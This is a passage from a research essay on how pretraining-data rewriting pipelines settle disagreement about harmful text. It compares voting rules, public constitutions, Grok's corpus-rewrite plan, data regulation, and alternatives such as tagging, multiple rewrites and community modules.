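Offering several similar options can also change the winner. Suppose 52% of annotators want a text rewritten, 48% want it kept, and the option with the most first choices wins. If the developer offers two nearly identical rewrites and their supporters split evenly, each gets 26% and the original wins. Conitzer and colleagues point out that near-duplicates badly affect the Borda count too. This matters for rewriting because models often produce many similar versions. HSPD, for example, generates 18 candidates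 for each text.

Annotators may also exaggerate. If two annotators score a text's harm at 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it is a 3, the average is 5. She can lower the average to 4, closer to her own view, by answering 0. If the developer used the median (the middle score) instead, the result would be 6 either way, and she would gain nothing by exaggerating.

A rewriting model may already reflect an earlier vote. Developers commonly train chatbots using a reward model, a program that learns to score answers from people's choices between two answers at a time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that under ideal conditions the standard method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would, which gives each answer points for its place in each person's ranking. If developers first keep only the majority's choice for each pair, as many do,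 the method instead ranks answers by how many pairings they win.

The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over divisive ones, and critics say this rewards blandness. That could be one reason Gemini turned a string of insults on 4chan into "I disagree with your assessment", although other parts of its training could also explain it.

### Asking the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project to let the public write a chatbot's rules. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, who proposed rules and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals.

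An algorithm sorted the participants into two groups who tended to vote alike. The researchers then scored each proposal *s* by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the probabilities that a member of each group *g* agrees with it:

GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*)

The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups agrees. The cut-off was 0.723, which a proposal would just reach if about 85% of each group agreed. Huang and colleagues chose this cut-off because it gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing one.

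The same formula applies to the joke and the slur, with the target group and the outsiders as the two groups. The proposal "this text is harmful" scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the joke and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the slur, so the joke scores higher even though more annotators objected to the slur. Both scores are far below the cut-off, as are the scores for "this text is harmless" (0.21 for the joke and 0.27 for the slur). Group-aware consensus works well for finding rules that nearly everyone accepts, but it doesn't settle what to do with a contested text, so the developer still needs a default.

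The number of groups matters too. If 85% of each of five groups agreed with a proposal, it would score only 0.44.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly fair, because the larger group couldn't simply outvote the smaller one. But the formula protects only people whom the algorithm groups together. Old people who vote like everyone else except on jokes about age would probably not form a group, so they could still be outvoted on those jokes.

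The researchers also influenced the result. They excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, and they removed proposals that were duplicate, nonsensical, irrelevant, hateful or offensive. By removing the hateful or offensive ones, they applied their own harm standard to the public's suggestions. Only 275 of the 1,127 proposals remained.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or Anthropic's. The models did about equally well on language and maths. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. However, its answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it declined to answer more often. The experiment did not change the pre-training data, but a developer could choose a rewriting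 rubric in the same way.

### Who votes, and on what

The choice of participants can change the result even when the method stays the same. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate their answers, collecting 8,011 conversations. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia.

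Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small sample of people choose one model for everybody. Larger samples usually chose better. In the US data, samples of 100 white people seemed to choose models that suited the whole population slightly better than those chosen by representative samples of 100. But non-white people were worse off, which a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed.

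No model was the favourite of a majority. US participants chose the most popular model at most 45% of the time when comparing it with three others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one model to satisfy everyone. That is surely right, but people can be content with their second choice, so the figure doesn't show that most would be dissatisfied with the most popular model. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the same dataset for experiments on fine-tuning models for individual users, which reduces the need to combine preferences.

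The result of a vote also depends on the options voters are offered. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious comfort or a secular reply for someone grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, and this range covered only 41% of people's preferences.

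This makes it difficult to learn what people want by asking them to choose between models' answers. When Zhang and colleagues had models generate four answers in the usual way, the set included one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. They used instructions like this to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. For 2,582 of the dataset's prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can use it to compare voting rules.

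A developer who let annotators vote on rewrites could run into the same problem. If a model offered them four polite versions of the tenant's complaint, no voting rule could select one that kept the insult.

### Grok and "the entire corpus of human knowledge"

The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* reports that in June 2025 Musk announced a plan for his company xAI to rewrite that corpus using a new version of its chatbot Grok, "adding missing information and deleting errors". It would then retrain Grok on the result. Musk complained that models trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage". He also asked users of X, his social network, to submit "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true.

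The plan's standard was truth, not harm. Correcting errors is a reasonable aim, but people disagree about what counts as an error. Asking for suggestions on X gives the most influence to people who follow Musk. The Decoder also reports that an xAI employee had changed Grok's instructions that February to make it ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI described the change as unauthorised and reversed it. Undoing a similar change to a whole training corpus would require training another model.

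xAI's later accounts of its training data don't mention the plan. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists public internet data, data from third parties and users, and "internally generated data", to which the company applied "standard data filtering procedures". xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from July, adds only that internal models generate synthetic data for "targeted training objectives".

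In August the company, now called SpaceXAI, gave more detail in the updated version, *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The company names Grok 4.3 as one of the models it uses to generate data and explains that synthetic data helps where specialised material is scarce. It still describes publicly available internet content as the primary source.

These documents suggest that Grok 4.5 did not learn mainly from a rewritten corpus, but they don't rule out that it did. "Internally generated data" could include rewritten web pages, and a company might list a rewritten page under its original source. Unlike the official summaries, Musk's public announcement described what he wanted to change.

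### Rules made by governments

China regulates the content of training data. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, issued in 2023, required providers to uphold "core socialist values" and banned generated content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They also required developers who label data to write clear labelling rules and check samples of the labels. In technical requirements published in 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee told developers not to use a source of training data if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful.

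These rules have some of the virtues of a good harm standard, including written instructions, quality checks and a published threshold. They also illustrate the main objection to giving the state this authority, since an exile's call to overthrow the Chinese government is harmful under the state's definition, whatever annotators or the public think. If 6% of the posts on a forum broke the rules, the 5% threshold would exclude the whole forum, including the 94% of posts that complied.

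Since January 1, 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The law lets developers choose their own harm standard.

xAI sued anyway, arguing that the law forces it to speak and to reveal trade secrets. In the complaint, which Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, the company wrote that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The case had reached a federal appeals court by July, when the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation, filed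 a brief in support of transparency. In the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that such laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

### What disclosure can and cannot do

A high-level summary reveals very little about a harm standard. In its August summary, SpaceXAI writes that it filtered its data "for quality and safety" and used keywords and classifiers to remove illegal content. It doesn't list the keywords, define safety or give a threshold, so a reader couldn't tell whether the tenant's complaint had survived. xAI's argument about trade secrets is also weaker for rubrics and thresholds, because a company can publish them without publishing its data.

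The data safety report cards that Maini and colleagues propose would be more useful, but they can show only that a dataset meets a rubric's standard, not that the standard is a good one. A collection of sermons, for example, would look less safe than a collection of recipes under Safety Pretraining's own rubric, which gives even brief mentions of religious belief a score of 2.

Developers could also publish flag rates by group, meaning the share of texts about each group that the harm standard marks for rewriting. These rates could reveal that a pipeline flags a far larger share of texts about women than of texts about men. Unequal rates would help outsiders choose which rewrites to examine, but they don't prove unfairness, since some groups attract more abuse than others.

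Flag rates can also hide a problem. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 posts about a group, and a fifth of the annotators belong to that group. 100 of the posts mock the group, and 70% of members and 30% of outsiders call them harmful. Another 100 are affectionate, and 10% of members and 70% of outsiders call them harmful. Nobody calls the other 800 harmful.

| Rule | Posts rewritten | Flag rate | Share of the group who call those posts harmful |
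|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all annotators | The 100 affectionate ones | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of the target group | The 100 mocking ones | 10% | 70% |

The flag rate is the same under both rules, but the developer rewrites entirely different posts under each. The last column shows the difference, but to publish that column she would have to ask members of the group about a sample of the posts she rewrote. She should also ask about a sample of the posts she kept, because under majority rule they include the mocking posts.

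Such figures would give the group good evidence for a complaint. But she could publish the table every year and still keep rewriting the affectionate posts, unless a law or the developer's own rules gave the group's members some authority over the standard.

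## Ways to intervene at the source without fixing one norm

Every voting rule produces one decision about each text, and rewriting applies that decision to everyone who later uses the model. A developer can limit the effect of that decision by rewriting fewer texts, or by adding information to a disputed text instead of changing it. She can also keep several versions of the text, or train a separate part of the model on it. Researchers have tested some of these designs on small models and others only on related problems. Two seem to be untested.

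### Rewriting only what nearly everyone condemns

The simplest design keeps the ordinary pipeline but raises the threshold for rewriting. The developer estimates what share of people would call a text harmful, and rewrites it only if the share is above, say, 90%. The developer would then rewrite a threat to stab a family but leave the tenant's remark about the stingy old goat unchanged.

A high threshold should change far less text than a low one. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that removing documents with Perspective API scores above 0.2 from the web dataset C4 left 85% of them, while cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.05 left 57% and 22%. These scores don't measure the share of people who would object to a text, but the figures suggest that the strictest standards mostly catch text that few readers would object to.

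The developer rewrites less text but needs more labels, because a handful of annotators can't establish near-total agreement. If 70% of people would object to a text, three annotators will all object 34% of the time. If there are 20 annotators and at least 19 must object, the chance falls below 1%.

No published experiment seems to have trained a model this way. Safety Pretraining offers some indirect support, because most of its safety gain came from refusals and lessons based on the most harmful texts, and much less from rewriting the milder ones.

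The design fails small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population and only its members recognise a slur, the share who object can't rise above 5%, however degrading the slur is. The text then stays in the data with no record that anyone objected.

### Good and bad sentences

Tagging keeps a disputed text but helps the model tell it apart from others. The method comes from conditional training, which Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied to toxic text in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They split documents into sentences, scored each sentence with Detoxify, and put a token meaning "good" or "bad" before it, depending on whether the score passed a threshold. The model then learned to predict the text, including the tokens, in the ordinary way.

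An ordinary model learns how likely each sentence *x* is in the data as a whole. If 5% of the sentences are bad, that is

P(*x*) = 0.95 P(*x* | good) + 0.05 P(*x* | bad)

A tagged model learns from both good and bad sentences, but it learns the two parts separately. When a user wants clean text, the system starts with the "good" token and so draws only on the good part.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The average toxicity of their output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with tags, and the tagged models did about as well as the ordinary ones on standard language tests. Adding the tags only for the last half or the last tenth of training was less effective. But Detoxify both assigned the tags and scored the output, which is the same circularity as in HSPD. The tagged models also became more toxic with each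 of ten rounds of adversarial prompts, though they remained much less toxic than the ordinary model.

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) tagged training text with plain sentences such as "This is a non-toxic post." In models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, this lowered the probability of a toxic continuation by 61% on average, compared with 17% for filtering. Most of the reduction appeared only when the prompt also began with such an instruction. One prompt breaks off partway through a woman's assertion about all African Americans. The model trained without tags completed it by saying that they are lazy. With the instruction, the tagged model had her assert that those in Philadelphia "have been treated as equals" in voting, a politer claim but no more reliable.

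Labelling text on this scale is practical for large developers. *Dolma* (2024) notes that Google reported using control tokens for toxicity in PaLM 2 but gave few details. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes adding a line of metadata to each training example, listing the example's type, language, domain and source. Those labels describe a text without judging it, so they are easier to agree on than a harm tag.

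### Steering away from a tag

By contrast, Safety Pretraining's harmfulness tag appears only in unsafe passages, so the model's probability for the tag at any point indicates how unsafe the text has become. Safe Beam Search uses this probability to choose among several unfinished answers, called beams. At each step it extends every beam with several likely next tokens, discards the half of these candidates most likely to be followed by the tag, and keeps the most likely of the rest.

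Suppose the model has written "My landlord is a stingy old" and the candidates for the next word are "goat" (tag probability 4%), "miser" (3%), "man" (1%) and "fellow" (0.5%). The search discards "goat" and "miser", then ranks the other two by how likely each is in ordinary English. Looking one token ahead for every candidate takes extra computation.

Maini and colleagues compared tagging during pre-training with adding tags only in later fine-tuning. After further training on school maths problems, the first model complied with about 8% of harmful requests and the second with about 30%. But the first model, unlike the second, had also learned from the rewrites, refusals and moral lessons, which had brought the rate down to 20.0% without any tags. The tag and the search together therefore account for roughly the last 12 points, which is still a large effect and more than twice what rewriting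 the milder texts achieved.

Sam and colleagues found that models trained with tags from the start refused harmless requests slightly more often when they used the search, but the answers they gave were more often helpful.

The search also discards half the candidates at every step. When all of them are harmless, slight differences in tag probability determine which ones it discards. If a biased classifier had tagged a disproportionate amount of African American English, the search could push the model towards standard English even in a conversation about the weather.

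For a pluralist, the tag's main advantage is that an operator can switch the search off. A tenants' forum could use ordinary decoding and get the goat back, while a retirement home could keep the search on. But because there is only one tag, neither operator can replace the tag's norm with a different one.

### Recording who objects

Besides a verdict, a tag could include the distribution of labels, for instance that 28% of readers object to the tenant's sentence, with rates of 38% among old readers and 18% among young ones. It could also name the norm the text violates, such as "disrespectful to elders", and the community that holds it. An operator could then ask for text that few old readers would mind, without adopting everyone else's objections.

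No published model seems to have learned from tags of either kind. The closest precedent is another method that Prabhumoye and colleagues tried, which puts a toxicity score in front of a passage. But it uses only two values. Passages scoring at least 0.5 get "toxicity: 0.5", and those below 0.1 get "toxicity: 0.1". Passages in between, where disagreement is likely to be greatest, get no tag.

The evidence is better on whether a model can learn to use tags about places. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent. They then asked questions whose answers vary by country, such as when the school year starts. When the prompt named the country, a model with 3 billion parameters trained without the labels shifted towards the right answer for both countries in 21.4% of pairs, compared with 24.1% for a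 model trained with them. At 1 billion parameters, the gain was 1.7 points instead of 2.8.

These gains are small, although they grew with model size. The labels record an article's origin, and an article from Japan may report facts about Japan without expressing any Japanese norm. A tag that states the norm directly might be easier to learn from, or it might be harder because norms vary more within a country than school calendars do.

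Someone would also have to write the tags. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a scenario and state the social norm that applies. They took 610 norms from 124 countries and regions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write scenarios in which people followed the norm, broke it or hadn't yet acted. For many of the violations, the model also learned to explain what the behaviour conflicted with. A developer could use such a model to draft norm tags, but the norms it learned come from existing datasets that few people in the countries concerned have seen.

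### Several versions of one text

Instead of describing different norms, a developer could apply them. She would rewrite each disputed text once for each norm and label the versions:

| Norm | The tenant's sentence in the training data |
|---|---|
| No mockery of age | "My landlord is a stingy man who hasn't fixed the boiler since March." |
| No personal insults | "My landlord hasn't fixed the boiler since March." |
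| Frank talk among tenants | The original |

The model would see the same complaint three times and could learn how the norms differ, and it would still learn from the original.

This is the most expensive way to handle disputed text. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a dataset once costs at most about a third as much as a training run, so three rewrites of everything could cost as much as training the model. Rewriting only the disputed texts would cost much less. Repetition is another problem, because the model would train on disputed complaints about boilers three times as often as undisputed ones unless the developer adjusted for it.

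The versions could also differ less than their labels suggest. A single rewriting model may give every community the same polite voice, or write a caricature of how old people talk. Safety Pretraining's dozen rewriting prompts varied only the format, not the harm standard. As with distribution tags, nobody seems to have trained a model on rewrites under several norms.

### An experiment to test both

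A researcher could test both designs by training six models on the same documents, about the size of *MAPLE*'s smaller ones:

- one on the original text;
- one with a single harmfulness tag;
- one with tags giving the share of each group that objects;
- one with the same tags shuffled between texts;
- one with a single rewrite of each disputed text;
- one with several rewrites, each labelled with its norm.

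The model trained with shuffled tags is a control. If it did as well as the model trained with correct tags, the information in the tags would have no effect. Following Mukherjee and colleagues, the researcher should name a community in the prompt for all six models, so that any difference between the models comes from training.

The test should include texts that groups judge in opposite ways, such as a joke about old people that mostly old readers mind and a reclaimed slur that mostly outsiders mind. Otherwise a model could pass by learning to be stricter for some communities than others. People whose labels weren't used in training would judge whether each answer fitted their community. *MAPLE*'s gains of two or three points came from 1,700 pairs of questions, so a test with a hundred texts would probably miss an effect of that size.

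Finally, the researcher could fine-tune each model towards a norm it hadn't learned and count how many examples that took. This would test whether the designs are easier to reverse than rewriting to one norm.

### Rewriting that keeps a dialect

When a developer does rewrite, she can try to protect the parts of a text that mark who wrote it. Besides the preservation prompt, which reduced the erasure of regional expressions by 29%, Navneet and colleagues tried two other methods. In the first, a program marked the regional expressions in 200 texts and made the model copy them, which reduced erasure by 47% and hardly changed the similarity score. In the second, the model wrote five versions and the program chose the one with the highest value of

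similarity − 0.3 × share of markers erased

This reduced erasure by 31%. HSPD already ranks its candidates by a formula, so a developer could easily add a term like this.

Both methods protect only the expressions on the researchers' list. A word list also can't protect a feature that consists of a missing word, such as the dropped "is" in "he at home", so the program would have to recognise the construction and copy the whole phrase.

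Keeping a word doesn't always keep its meaning. Navneet and colleagues found that the preservation prompt made one model, Mistral-7B, more likely to retain "kindly" as mere politeness, without its respect for rank. Cases like this rose from 8% to 23%. A constraint also can't preserve a marker that the harm standard requires removing, such as a reclaimed slur.

Zaghouani recommends keeping the raw text as an archive, recording every change so that others can reverse it where possible, labelling synthetic text, and having native speakers review the results. The archive may be the most useful of these for a rewriting pipeline because it lets the next developer start again from what people wrote, though it doesn't improve the current model.

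### Separate modules for separate communities

A developer could also keep one general model and add a smaller model for each community. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a large model working with six smaller ones, each fine-tuned on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news or social media. The small models comment on a user's question. The large model then summarises all the comments, picks the one that fits a requested perspective, or combines the answers it gives based on each comment, weighted by each community's share of the population.

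The system's summaries covered 68.5% more of the relevant values on average. It was also better at adopting a given perspective, and improved most on political parties, the kind of difference its small models had been trained on. A community without a body of text to train on would gain much less. Because the large model writes the final answer, that answer may also keep a community's opinions but lose its way of expressing them.

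Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, trained separate modules on different datasets alongside a frozen public model. Anyone running the combined model can leave out a module, which removes everything learned from its data. Shi and colleagues suggest that a researcher might switch on a module trained on toxic content to build a toxicity classifier, while the module stayed off in a general chatbot. This approach would suit posts that annotators disagree about. However, the modules covered subjects and sources such as news, code and Reddit, so it is unknown whether norms would separate as cleanly.

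*CuMA* (2026), a later system, adds adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and chooses between them using demographic information. NORMCRAFT, another later system, leaves the answering model unchanged and gives it a written norm to consider. This raised the share of a small Qwen model's answers that mentioned a relevant norm from 52.4% to 76.8% on one benchmark. But an untrained norm-writer given three examples reached 74.1%, and it scored slightly higher than the trained one, 75% to 73%, when people checked answers to 50 scenarios. Most of the benefit seems to come from writing down a norm before answering. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a request for sunscreen advice also gets advice on culturally appropriate clothing, which some users will not want.

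*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) argues that communities are the right unit because a universal standard hides real differences and a personal one needs too much data about each user. That is a reasonable compromise, but demographics explain only a small share of individual variation, which is a reason to define communities by shared values instead of age or nationality. Some communities' norms are also unacceptable. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, calls for protections against practices like caste segregation and domestic violence to apply everywhere, whatever the local majority thinks. A modular system would need to put these protections in the part that every community shares.

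### One pipeline and three texts

Several of these designs fit together. Suppose a developer rewrites a text if more than 90% of a broad pool of annotators call it harmful, tags it if between 20% and 90% do, and otherwise leaves it alone:

| Text | Share who object | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| A writer's threat to stab the members of a Muslim family | 97% | A rewrite: "A man threatened to stab a Muslim family." |
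| The tenant's complaint about the stingy old goat | 28% (old people 38%, young people 18%) | The original, with a tag giving all three figures |
| "My husband and I are looking for a flat with a working boiler." | 5% | The original |

The rewritten threat has to keep the word "Muslim", which HSPD's version dropped. The tenant's insult stays, and an old reader's objection to it is recorded.

Less serious mistakes are more likely than serious ones. If only five annotators saw the tenant's sentence, there is a 19% chance that none of them would object and it would go untagged. The chance that all five would object and the pipeline would rewrite it is about 1 in 580.

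If 80% of the pool objects to any mention of gay couples, this pipeline keeps the word "husband" in the third text but tags the sentence. A search that avoided heavily tagged text would then steer the model away from gay couples. The thresholds can't prevent this, so the developer would need to exempt mere mentions of a group before tagging anything. She could also lower the threshold for small groups by tagging a text whenever 20% of the group it targets object.

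The corpus that Prabhumoye and colleagues scored with Perspective API gives a rough idea of scale. About 73.6% of its passages scored below 0.2 and 4.14% scored above 0.5. If shares of annotators followed the same pattern, which they may not, the pipeline would leave alone 736,000 of every million passages, tag at least 220,000 and rewrite at most 41,000. But each passage was about 2,000 tokens long, and Korbak and colleagues found that tags worked much better on single sentences, so the developer would need far more than one score per passage.

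### The vocabulary of the tags

Critics can object that a tag also encodes a norm, because somebody decides whether to ask annotators about harm or offence and which groups get their own figure. Surveys rarely ask whether people are landlords, so the tag on the tenant's sentence would probably omit the group with the most reason to complain. Letting a model describe the broken norm avoids a fixed list, but the model then chooses the wording.

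The objection is correct, but a bad tag does less damage than a bad rewrite because the original text is still there. A later developer who disagrees with the tags can replace them and train again, though a model already trained on the old tags is harder to correct.

### Misuse of the text that stays

People can also misuse what these designs keep. Prabhumoye and colleagues' models learned an instruction to complete a text "in a toxic manner" as well as a non-toxic one. Tags that record who objects would make misuse worse, because a troll could ask for text that 95% of old people would hate. A company can block such requests in its own chatbot, but not in a model whose weights it has released.

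Agreement among annotators is also the wrong test for dangerous information. Nineteen annotators out of twenty may see only dull chemistry in instructions for making a poison, and the pipeline would then leave the instructions in. The developer needs a separate rule for such texts, written by people who can recognise them. Agreement thresholds suit disputes about insults and respect, which are largely about how an ordinary reader reacts.

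### Labels from models

People can't label billions of sentences, so models would have to estimate most of the shares. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) reports that models' offensiveness labels correlate strongly with both the average and the majority of human labels. On three of five datasets, the models matched the other annotators better than individual people did. But this pipeline depends on the spread of judgments, and models often fail to detect when people are evenly divided.

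The developer could use human labelers to check the texts that a model selects for rewriting, since those are the ones she will lose. If 20 people each judged the same random sample of 1,000 of these texts, that would take 20,000 labels, however large the corpus was. If one in ten of all the proposed rewrites lacked near-total agreement, the estimate from the sample would be roughly 8% to 12%, apart from errors in the labels themselves. The 20 people would have to include members of each text's target group, or they could approve the model's mistakes.
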